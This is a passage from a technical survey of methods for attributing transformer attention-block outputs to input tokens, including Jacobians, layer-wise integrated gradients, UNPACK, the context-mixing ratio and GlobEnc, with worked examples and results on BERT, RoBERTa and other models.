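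Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens whose transformed vectors are $+1$ and $-1$, so its output is 0. Raising the first token's score by 0.2 increases its weight to 0.55 and moves the output to 0.10. If both transformed vectors were $+1$, the weights would shift just as much, but the output would stay at 1.

This suggests when frozen weights are fairly safe. Do and Thai prove that the query-gating matrix can be no larger than

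$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|W\|\,\|W_{QK}\|\,D_i^2\left(1 - \sum_m \alpha_{i,m}^2\right),$$

where $D_i$ is the largest distance between any two attended vectors. The last factor is 0.5 when two tokens share the attention equally, 0.18 when the split is 90 to 10, and zero when one token has everything. Key gating also disappears in that last case, because $x_j$ then equals the mean. The result covers only small changes, though. Deleting a token that holds 90% of the attention is a large one.

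The paper also gives the Jacobian of layer normalization, which has a frozen-scale term and a correction. With $c = y_i - m(y_i)$, and leaving the small constant aside, the output changes by

$$\left(\frac{\delta\, C}{s(y_i)} - \frac{(\delta \cdot c)\,c}{d\,s(y_i)^3}\right)\odot\gamma .$$

Removing token 3, for example, means $\delta = -(0, 1, 1, 2)$. The frozen-scale term is $(0.5, 0, 0, -0.5)$, as before, and the correction adds $(-0.25, -0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. The predicted output is $(1.25, 0.75, -0.75, -1.25)$, much closer to the recomputed $(1.18, 0.78, -0.78, -1.18)$ than the frozen-scale prediction. Some error remains because removing a token is not a small change.

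Do and Thai looked for changes that shrink when the attention weights are fixed but grow when the weights can respond, and found them in GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. At one position in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, every direction in a 47-dimensional space behaved this way. A random search found no such directions within its budget, so they may be unusual. The comparison across models was also limited to two prompts per model and randomly chosen 64-dimensional subspaces. It shows that fixing the weights can give the wrong answer about whether a change grows, but not how often this happens for changes that occur in practice.

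The main drawback of a Jacobian is that it doesn't split the output. It describes what a small change would do, and multiplying it by the incoming vectors brings back the conservation problem. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compares the two kinds of measurement. One measure split a model's preference between two answers into contributions from its components, with the final normalization held fixed. The other used derivatives to measure how changes pass through the same components. The two measures had opposite signs for a feed-forward network in Qwen2.5 and an attention component in Llama 3.2.

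### Averaging over a path

A derivative at a single point can miss most of what happens when a token goes from absent to present. Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply it inside each layer and call the method Layer-wise Integrated Gradients. The attention weights vary along the path, and so does the normalization's scale in the parts of the method that include it.

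Integrated gradients needs a single number to explain, so they use the distance that the output has travelled. For one attention head, let $o_i(a)$ be the output at position $i$ when all inputs are a fraction $a$ of the way from their baselines $x^0_j$ to their actual values. Token $j$'s contribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(x_{j,k} - x^0_{j,k}\right)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \,\|o_i(a) - o_i(0)\|}{\partial x_{j,k}}\,da .$$

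Over all tokens, these contributions add up to $\|o_i(1) - o_i(0)\|$, the distance from the baseline. This decomposition is also complete, but it discards the direction of each token's contribution.

The contributions depend heavily on the baseline. Suzuki and colleagues tried a zero vector for every token and, separately, a copy of $x_i$ for every token. With the copies, all tokens start out identical, so the path measures what the differences between them add. But $x_i$ doesn't change along this path, so token $i$'s contribution to its own position is always zero. This is a drawback in a model where a token's own vector supplies most of the block's output.

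They offer two repairs. The first uses the zero-vector baseline to compute the ratio of the token's own contribution to the other tokens' contribution. The second computes that ratio from the attention weights, as $\alpha_{i,i}/(1-\alpha_{i,i})$, which brings back the assumption that weight equals contribution. They leave open whether either repair is uniquely justified.

Their main experiment tested consistency within a layer, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of parsed English text). They computed each token's contribution to a head, multiplied it by the head's contribution to the layer's output, and added up the products over heads. They compared the result with contributions computed for the layer as a whole. Both lists of contributions sum to one, so two lists with all the contribution on different tokens would be 1.41 apart.

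| Baseline for the whole layer | Best baseline for the attention | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of $x_i$ | Copies of $x_i$ | 0.214 |
| Zero vectors | Copies, with the first repair | 0.769 |
| Copies, with the first repair | Copies, with the first repair | 0.784 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances between rows, because each row has its own reference. Within a row, the attention baseline made the most difference. Switching between the two best baselines for the rest of the layer changed the distance by only about 0.001.

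The distance of 0.214 looks good, but in that row both methods assign zero to the token itself, so the comparison leaves out the token's own share. The larger distances may come more from the residual connection than from the attention weights, because the head-by-head calculation holds the residual fixed and passes credit only through attention, while the whole-layer calculation with a zero baseline also includes the residual route.

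The method also requires a lot of computation. It usually takes gradients at 32 points along each path, for every head and output position, and the researchers chose BERT-base partly to limit the computation. They note that a straight path may pass through vectors unlike any the model processes in normal use. A zero baseline causes a further problem for layer normalization. In the worked example, every point on the path from zero to $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ is a multiple of the same vector and normalizes to the same output, so the entire change happens at the start. BERT's biases lessen this problem, but 32 evenly spaced points could still miss much of the change.

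### Splitting the attention scores

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep the attention weights fixed but also ask where they came from. Their method, UNPACK, relies on the fact that the score entering the softmax is linear in the key's vector when the query is fixed, and linear in the query's vector when the key is fixed. In a pre-norm model, the vector at each position is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, $x_j = \sum_k c_{k,j}$. Normalization aside, the score therefore splits in two ways:

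$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} = \sum_k x_i W_{QK}\, c_{k,j}^{\top} = \sum_k c_{k,i}\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} .$$

UNPACK starts from the model's predicted word and passes credit backwards. When credit reaches an attention head, UNPACK divides it among the attended tokens according to how far each one's weighted value vector points along the direction being explained. It then splits each token's credit equally between the key, the query and the value, and divides each third among the earlier components that supplied it. For example, if a token has 0.6 units of credit, its key receives 0.2. If one component supplied 3 of the 4 points in the matching score and another supplied 1, they get 0.15 and 0.05 of that 0.2. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

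This recovers some of what the token vectors miss. Chen and colleagues checked it on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, where the model reads a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should continue with "Alice". Earlier experiments had shown that certain heads suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK found the suppressing heads in the query branch every time, with a median rank of 1, but in the key branch in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. A sum with frozen attention weights has no query branch, so it cannot show this effect.

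The advantage is much smaller on a general test of token scores. The researchers blanked out input tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the gap between the two curves of the predicted word's probability, where a larger gap is better.

| Method | Gap, GPT-2 small, 300 sentences |
|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 |
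| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 |
| Random order | −0.001 |

AttnLRP passes credit through the softmax, while its variant CP-LRP treats the attention pattern as fixed. The comparison between them favours crediting the attention weights. But Information Flow Routes, which follows only the vectors that components pass on and gives no credit to keys or queries, does practically as well as UNPACK. At least on this test, how a method measures contributions seems to matter as much for ranking input tokens as whether it credits the attention scores.

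UNPACK's extra credit also depends on choices that don't follow from the mathematics, such as the equal three-way split. A component that raises every token's score by the same amount receives key credit, although such a shift doesn't change the softmax's output. The gating terms of Do and Thai avoid this by subtracting the mean. Large positive and negative shares can nearly cancel, so the method needs a lower limit on its denominators. Without that limit, its rankings fell to chance level in a small test on 15 prompts.

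UNPACK also still measures contribution. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name, as a bias would, while heads known to matter for the task received less credit when the repetition was removed. Distinguishing these two kinds of component required a matched set of control prompts. UNPACK needs only one forward pass and no gradients, but it still divides by the observed standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on post-norm models such as BERT. Value Zeroing instead sets a token's value vector to zero and recomputes the layer's output, including normalization, but keeps the original attention weights.

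## Scoring tokens by vector length: Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021

Once the output is a sum of token vectors, the simplest score for a token is the length of its vector. Kobayashi and colleagues applied this score to the whole attention block in 2021, a year after they had introduced it for the attention alone:

$$c_{i,j} = \|t_{i,j}\| .$$

In the worked example, the token vectors at position 1 have lengths of 1.58, 1.00 and 0.71, so token 1 contributes most to its own position and token 3 least.

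### The context-mixing ratio

The 2021 study was mainly about how much the block mixes in from other tokens, compared with how much it preserves of the vector already at that position. To measure this, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors of all the other tokens and take the length of the total:

$$r_i = \frac{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i} t_{i,j}\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{j \neq i} t_{i,j}\right\| + \|t_{i,i}\|} .$$

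This is the context-mixing ratio. It is 0 if the other tokens add nothing and 0.5 if their combined vector is as long as the token's own. The token's own vector $t_{i,i}$ includes both the residual connection and the token's attention to itself.

In the example, the vectors of tokens 2 and 3 add up to $(0, 0.5, -0.5, 0)$, which has a length of 0.71, so the ratio is $0.71/(0.71 + 1.58) = 0.31$. Adding the two vectors' lengths instead would give a higher ratio, $1.71/(1.71 + 1.58) = 0.52$, because it ignores that their first and last coordinates cancel completely. Token 3 lowers the ratio, which would be 0.39 if the other tokens' total included only token 2's vector.

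The ratio compares the sizes of two vectors and ignores the angle between them, so a ratio of 0.31 doesn't mean that 31% of the output came from other tokens. Measured along the direction of the output, as in the projection score, tokens 2 and 3 together supply 25%.

### Five estimates of the same quantity

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the ratio in 32 masked language models: BERT models of several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained without the task of judging whether two passages belong together. They used 992 passages from Wikipedia, 872 sentences from film reviews, 1,000 sentence pairs from ten genres and 1,000 news sentences. In the Wikipedia passages, they masked about 12% of the tokens, as in BERT's training.

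Kobayashi and colleagues compared five ways of computing the ratio. The first uses only attention weights and takes the share that goes to other tokens. The second replaces the weights with weighted vectors. The third uses attention weights again and adds the fixed half residual from rollout. The fourth uses the weighted vectors and the actual residual, and the fifth adds layer normalization to the fourth, which gives $r_i$ as defined above. The table shows each ratio averaged over tokens and layers on Wikipedia, next to its value in the worked example, where the attention weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

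| What the estimate includes | Worked example | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 75% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted vectors | 63% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, fixed half residual | 38% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted vectors, actual residual | 40% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weighted vectors, actual residual, normalization | 31% | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection makes by far the largest difference. Including it at its actual size lowers BERT-base's ratio from 85.2% to 22.3%, and including normalization lowers it another 3.5 points, to 18.8%. At that ratio, a token's own vector is 4.3 times as long as the combined vector from all other tokens. The estimate with the fixed residual is always half the attention-weight estimate, so it cannot exceed 50%, and it stays close to 50% in a model that attends mostly to other tokens.

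These are averages over very different cases. For single tokens in BERT-base, the full ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%.

The average ratio hardly depends on the text. It stayed between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, even though the Wikipedia passages average 122 tokens and the news sentences 21. The attention-weight estimate fell from 97.1% on Wikipedia to 91.7% on news. Text length alone probably explains part of that drop, since a token that spread its attention evenly would give itself 0.8% of it in a 122-token text and 4.8% in a 21-token text. Across the 25 training seeds, the average ratio was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The original BERT-base is slightly higher, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap to the older estimates.

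### Why the ratio is so low

The residual connection adds the incoming vector unchanged, so the ratio falls well below one half only if the attention output is much shorter than that vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this partly to the value and output projections, which together turn $x_j$ into $f^h(x_j)$. To get one number per layer, they assume all heads give a token the same attention weight, so the heads' maps sum to a single map $f(x) = \sum_h f^h(x)$. They then estimate how much $f$ changes the length of a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates.

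A matrix stretches or shrinks space by fixed factors, called singular values, along $d$ perpendicular directions. The random vector has an expected squared length of $d$, and rotating it doesn't change its distribution, so we can describe it by its coordinates along those directions. The map multiplies the $k$-th of these coordinates by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The expected squared length afterwards is $\sum_k \sigma_k^2$, which gives

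$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k^2} .$$

For example, with two coordinates and singular values of 1.2 and 0.4, this expansion rate is $\sqrt{(1.44 + 0.16)/2} = 0.89$. In BERT-base the average over layers is 0.88, so the projections shorten a random vector by 12% on average.

| Model | Layers | Expansion rate | Ratio before normalization | Ratio for the whole block | Ratio the rate alone would give |
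|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 19.1% | 14.9% | 44% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 22.3% | 18.8% | 47% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 47% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 29.6% | 27.2% | 57% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 55% |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 65% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.8% | 19.7% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 19.6% | 16.2% | 57% |

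The explanation fits the six BERT models well. Their order by expansion rate is the same as their order by ratio before normalization. Kobayashi and colleagues also point out that models with fewer layers mix more, from 14.9% in BERT-large to 37.3% in BERT-tiny.

RoBERTa-base is an exception. Its projections lengthen a random vector by 30% on average, about as much as BERT-small's, but its ratio for the whole block is only 16.2%, the second lowest in the table. The projections lengthen the vector by at least 10% in every layer, so the 30% isn't an effect of averaging over layers. Kobayashi and colleagues describe shrinking as a stable tendency of the commonly used large models, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure for RoBERTa-base. The two RoBERTa models also break the pattern for model size, since the larger one mixes more.

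A second problem, which applies to BERT too, is that the expansion rate seems to explain the differences between BERT models much better than it explains why the ratio is low. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of the ratio the expansion rate could produce by itself, assuming that all attention goes to other tokens and that the attention's output is as long as the incoming vector times the rate. For BERT-base this gives $0.88/1.88 = 47\%$. Getting down to 22.3% requires an output only 0.29 times as long as the token's own vector, so something besides the projections must shorten it by a further factor of about three. The same calculation gives a factor between 3.0 and 3.4 for all six BERT models, 3.8 for RoBERTa-large and 5.3 for RoBERTa-base. These factors are approximate because they come from averages.

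Some of the missing factor may come from using a random vector in the estimate. Real incoming vectors are far from random, and Kobayashi and colleagues cite evidence that vectors from the same text point in similar directions. If $f$ shrinks vectors in those directions, the true rate is lower than the estimate. The explanation could then hold for RoBERTa-base too, but checking this would require measuring $\|f(x)\|/\|x\|$ on actual text.

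Averaging also shortens vectors. Attention weights add up to one, so a head's output is a weighted average, in which vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1, each with a weight of 0.25, average to a vector of length 0.5.

### High attention on short vectors

The other cause that Kobayashi and colleagues propose within the attention is that large weights tend to fall on short vectors. For any head,

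$$\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\Big\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(x_j)\| .$$

If 90% of the attention goes to a vector of length 0.1 and the rest to vectors of length 1, the output's length is at most 0.19. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same inequality in a study of diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many positions over repeated passes. A head's attention must total 100%, but when most of it goes to tokens with short value vectors, the residual connection passes the old vector on almost unchanged.

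The tendency is clearest for BERT's separator token and weaker for other tokens. In their 2020 study, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation between weight and length of −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for the remaining tokens. This explanation therefore works for heads that attend mostly to special tokens and punctuation, as many of BERT's heads do, but it can't explain a short output from a head that attends to ordinary words.

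Brunner, Liu and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They proved that when a text has more tokens than a head has coordinates (64 in BERT-base), different attention weights can generally produce exactly the same output. When they removed the part of BERT's attention weights that cannot affect the output, the peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

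### The effect of the gain

Layer normalization lowers the ratio further in all eight models in the table. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the gain causes this by shrinking the vector from the attention, which emphasizes the residual.

The normalization's divisor can't explain the change in the ratio, because both lengths contain the same $1/s(y_i)$, which cancels. The change must come from the gain, the centring, or both, and comparing the ratio before and after normalization doesn't separate them. In the worked example, where the gain is 1 everywhere, centring alone lowers the ratio from 0.40 to 0.31. Its effect is probably much smaller in BERT-base, where centring removes one direction out of 768 rather than one out of four. Repeating the measurement with the gain set to 1 would show how much of the change comes from centring.

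The effect varies widely between models. Normalization lowers the figure for BERT-large from 19.1% to 14.9%, but for RoBERTa-large only from 19.8% to 19.7%. Particular models therefore learned to weight the residual heavily, and the block's design doesn't require it.

Even in BERT, the effect may not last to the end of the layer. Modarressi and colleagues found that the most extreme gains in the layer's two normalizations tend to oppose each other, so the second may restore some of what the first shrinks. The second residual connection, around the feed-forward network, is also strong. The 2023 follow-up by Kobayashi and colleagues found that in most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, this connection carries vectors more than twice as long as the network's output.

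### Layers and mask tokens

Mixing declines with depth. The rank correlation between a layer's number and its average ratio was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base.

Later decoder models show a related pattern. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the length of the attention output by the length of the residual vector in Llama 3.1 70B. On ten school-level maths problems, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few. It differs from the context-mixing ratio because the attention output includes the token's attention to itself. Part of the decline also occurs because Llama, unlike BERT, is a pre-norm model. Each layer adds to the residual vector and nothing rescales it between layers, so the vector grows and an attention output of constant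 length becomes a smaller fraction of it.

The mask token is an exception to the decline in BERT's ratio. In the middle and later layers its ratio is between 19% and 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for all tokens. The other models and datasets also showed relatively high ratios for mask tokens in these layers. This makes sense, because BERT has to infer a masked word from the context. For ordinary tokens, BERT's training mostly rewards reproducing the word already there, which Kobayashi and colleagues see as a reason for the low ratio overall.

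The classification token behaves less consistently. It mixes most in the first layer in BERT-large and both RoBERTa models, and in the last or second-to-last layer in the other models. Kobayashi and colleagues connect late mixing to the task of judging whether two passages belong together, which BERT was trained to do from this token and RoBERTa was not. That fits RoBERTa, but BERT-large was trained on the task and still mixes most in its first layer, though its mixing is also relatively high in later layers.

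### Word frequency

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the ratio depends on how common a word is. They ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training text, with "the" at rank 1, and correlated the rank with the ratio. In BERT-base the correlation was −0.54, so common words tend to take in more context than rare words, which keep more of their own vectors. They compare this to older methods of summarizing text, which give frequent words less weight because they carry less information.

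Their 2020 study had found a similar pattern in what words contribute to other positions. More frequent words had shorter transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. Frequent words thus add little to the output at other positions and also contribute less to the output at their own.

The finding about the ratio doesn't generalize well, however:

| Model | Correlation before normalization | Correlation for the whole block |
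|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In the smaller models the relationship vanishes or reverses. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only larger models have enough capacity to learn it, but they could not test this on RoBERTa because they could not reproduce its training data to count the words. The correlation also varies with the training seed. It averaged −0.36 across the 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the original's −0.54 is relatively strong. On the other three datasets the original's correlation was about −0.4.

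Normalization also weakens or reverses the correlation in the four largest models. In BERT-medium, measuring only the attention and the residual connection gives a correlation of −0.41, which would suggest that the model treats common words differently, but measuring the whole block gives almost no correlation.

### Context that arrives through the residual connection

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that residuals dominate the ratio, even though from the second layer on a residual also carries context from earlier layers. Counting the whole residual as the token's own contribution would then understate how much context the output contains.

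This is correct, and it limits what one can infer from an average of 18.8%. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of what was at a position and took the rest from other positions, the original token's share after 12 layers would be $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, ignoring anything that leaves a position and later returns. The final vector would then consist mostly of context, even though each layer preserved most of its input.

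Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure the accumulated effect in BERT-base. They computed how sensitive the vector at each position is to every input token, then took the share of that sensitivity due to the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens were no longer the largest contributor to their own position.

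The 30.6% after a single layer is compatible with a token's own vector being much longer than the rest within one block, because the two measures differ. Brunner and colleagues divide by the sum of all the tokens' separate sensitivities, and their texts averaged 58 tokens, so many small effects add up without cancelling. This also explains the difference between 0.52 and 0.31 in the worked example. Their gradients also don't account for the size of the input vectors, and they pass through the feed-forward network, which the ratio excludes.

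They also found that most tokens remain recognizable. A linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same text, recovered the right token for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues cite this result as consistent with low mixing. It is, but a vector could also be mostly context and still be matched to the right token, because the search only has to distinguish that token from the others in its own text.

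The ratio still measures how much one attention block adds from other positions, relative to how much it keeps of the vector it received. The objection doesn't apply in the first layer, where the incoming vectors are the input embeddings. Anyone combining layers by rollout needs a ratio like this for every layer, instead of the fixed weight of one half. However, Modarressi and colleagues got poor results when they combined the length scores themselves this way.

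A low ratio is limited evidence that attention is unimportant, because a short vector can still change a prediction if it points in the right direction. Kobayashi and colleagues propose that low ratios may explain why other researchers could remove many attention heads, or replace their learned patterns with uniform ones, with little loss in performance. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that later layers change the residual vector much less than earlier ones, yet skipping them affected the model's current prediction about as much. Their test skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

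Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on sentences with a gap whose correct form depends on one other word. For example, in "The pictures of Martha ... not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do". BERT chose the right form in 96% of such sentences, but the length scores for the whole attention block were so low for the decisive word that BERT would seem unable to use it. Length scores for the attention alone identified the word much better, as did Value Zeroing, Mohebbi and colleagues' own method.

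The residual connection can explain only part of this failure. It raises the gap's own score, which reduces every other token's share of the total. But it affects the other tokens' vectors only through the common divisor $s(y_i)$, which leaves their order unchanged. If "pictures" ranks above "Martha" for the attention alone but below it for the whole block, the centring or the gain must have reversed them.

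The length score is still used as a baseline. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) derived it for Llama, Qwen and Gemma decoders to study whether different models combine context in similar ways. They trained an image classifier to recognize texts from the score maps of some models and tested it on maps from another. On Qwen2-1.5B, it identified 18.5% of the texts from length scores, compared with 52.6% from attention weights averaged over heads and layers. The test measures how well the maps agree between models, so a score could do poorly on it and still be accurate for each model.

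## Adding the second layer normalization: GlobEnc

Modarressi and colleagues argued that scores for the attention block alone may not describe the whole layer. Their method, GlobEnc, carries the token vectors on through the second residual connection and layer normalization to the layer's output. It includes everything in the layer except the feed-forward network's own contribution.

### From the block's output to the layer's output

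The vector that enters the second normalization is the block's output plus what the feed-forward network computes from it:

$$z_i = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i) .$$

The second residual connection passes on $\tilde{x}_i$ unchanged, and with it the token vectors $t_{i,j}$. GlobEnc then splits the second normalization the way Kobayashi and colleagues split the first:

$$\hat{t}_{i,j} = \frac{t_{i,j} - m(t_{i,j})}{s(z_i)} \odot \gamma_2 .$$

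Here $\gamma_2$ is the second normalization's gain, and $\gamma_1$ will stand for the first's. Token $j$'s score at position $i$ is the length $\|\hat{t}_{i,j}\|$.

These vectors don't add up to the layer's output. With $g(u)$ for the same centring, division and gain applied to any vector $u$, the exact equation is

$$\mathrm{LN}_2(z_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat{t}_{i,j} + g\left(\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i)\right) + g(e_i) + \beta_2 .$$

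The last two terms come from biases, which the 2021 method also leaves out. Omitting the feed-forward term is new, and Modarressi and colleagues do so because the network's nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum. For example, if a function sets negative numbers to zero, applying it to 2 and −1 separately and adding the results gives 2, but applying it to their sum gives 1. BERT uses a smoother function with the same problem.

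In the worked example, the block's output is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Suppose the feed-forward network adds $(0.75, -0.75, 0.75, -0.75)$ and the second gain is 1 everywhere. Then $z_i$ is $(1.75, 0.25, -0.25, -1.75)$, its standard deviation is 1.25, and the layer's output is $(1.4, 0.2, -0.2, -1.4)$. GlobEnc's three vectors are the old token vectors divided by 1.25, and they add up to $(0.8, 0.8, -0.8, -0.8)$. This sum leaves out the network's contribution, so its second coordinate is 0.8, while the layer's output there is 0.2.

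Modarressi and colleagues point out that the network still influences the scores through $s(z_i)$. This influence is quite limited, because layer normalization divides every token's vector at position $i$ by the same $s(z_i)$. In the example, the three tokens' shares of the total length stay at 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22 whatever the network adds.

The divisor $s(z_i)$ can matter once GlobEnc combines layers by rollout, without the fixed half residual, because the rows of the paper's score matrices don't have to sum to one. A position with long vectors therefore passes on more to the next layer than a position with short ones, and a large $s(z_i)$ reduces what position $i$ passes on. Rescaling every row to sum to one would remove both effects.

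Later measurements suggest that leaving out the feed-forward network has a modest effect in most layers. In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues compared BERT-base's length scores before and after the network, measuring change as one minus the rank correlation. The network changed the scores by 0.21 on average, but the second residual connection and the second normalization removed much of that change by the end of the layer. The residual connection reduced it less in layers 10 and 11, where the network's output is larger relative to the vector that bypasses it.

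### Testing the components one at a time

To find out which components matter, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks: identifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and deciding whether a post is hate speech (HateXplain). The classifier uses only the classification token's final vector, so they took that token's row in the combined matrix as the scores of the input tokens.

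They compared these scores with a gradient-based measure known as saliency. If $x^0_j$ is token $j$'s input embedding and $y_c$ is the model's output score for the correct class, then

$$\mathrm{saliency}_j = \left\| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x^0_j} \odot x^0_j \right\| .$$

The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over the validation examples. All the rows use rollout.

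| What the scores include | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, GlobEnc's mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weighted vectors, fixed half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weighted vectors, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
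| The same, plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing attention weights with weighted vectors and from using the residual connection at its actual size. The fixed half residual helps much less. The third row shows the effect of the residual separately. Its scores use the raw attention weights between different tokens, but each token's weight on itself is set so that the context-mixing ratio matches GlobEnc's. That change alone raises the HateXplain correlation from 0.13 to 0.53, although the ratio comes from GlobEnc, the method this row is compared with.

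The first normalization by itself ruins the scores, but adding the second as well gives the best result on every task. The gain over using no normalization at all is small, between 0.03 and 0.06. For comparison, the standard deviation of GlobEnc's correlation between examples was 0.09 to 0.17. On BERT-large and on ELECTRA, a similar model trained to spot replaced words, the gain was often larger:

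| Model and task | Residual, no normalization | First normalization added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SST-2 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large, HateXplain | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-base, SST-2 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA-base, MNLI | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| ELECTRA-base, HateXplain | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.47 |

Combining layers matters as much as the choice of components. On SST-2, the last layer's GlobEnc scores without rollout reached a correlation of only 0.41, about the same as the 0.40 for weighted vectors alone. With rollout, which multiplies the layers together, GlobEnc reached 0.77 and weighted vectors 0.44. Including the residual connection therefore helps mainly when the layers are combined, which makes sense because the residual carries information from earlier layers forward.

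The correlation also levels off after the first few layers. Modarressi and colleagues take this to mean that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and makes only minor adjustments later. They may be right, but rollout alone could cause some of the levelling off. If a token's own vector dominates in the later layers, multiplying by another layer's matrix barely changes the scores.

In two example sentences that the model classified correctly, the combined scores highlight "meaningful" in "a deep and meaningful film" and "waste" in "big fat waste of time". In the first few layers, the classification token's largest score is for itself.

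### Why one normalization makes the scores worse

The collapse is surprising because the first normalization is part of the model, and the 2021 split handles it exactly. Modarressi and colleagues first checked whether rollout caused the collapse. They compared the scores layer by layer with Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient measure that Brunner and colleagues had used to track context in BERT. For each pair of positions, this method computes how every coordinate of a layer's output responds to every coordinate of its input. Modarressi and colleagues multiplied these derivatives by the input's coordinates and took the square root of the sum of squares.

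The scores with only the first normalization agreed much less with this measure than the other two versions did, so the problem already exists in single layers. The comparison covered only 256 SST-2 sentences because the measure took hours to compute instead of seconds. A sentence of 25 tokens has $25 \times 768 = 19{,}200$ output coordinates per layer, and each needs its own gradient.

Hidden Token Attribution measures effects on the layer's output, while the 2021 scores describe the attention block's output. A mismatch between them means that the lengths of the 2021 vectors are a poor guide to tokens' effects on the layer's output, but the vectors may still describe the attention block correctly.

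Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to the gains in the two normalizations. Most gains in a layer are similar, but a few are extreme. They counted a gain as an outlier if it was at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean, and found strong negative correlations between the two normalizations' outliers. They speculate that the two sets of outliers partly cancel, so including only one set distorts the scores.

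In matrix form, with $C$ for centring, one can write GlobEnc's vectors as

$$\hat{t}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{s(y_i)\,s(z_i)}\; u_{i,j}\, C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1)\, C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_2) .$$

Apart from the second centring, the gains of the two layer normalizations multiply coordinate by coordinate, so a first gain of 10 and a second gain of 0.1 would have the same effect as two gains of 1.

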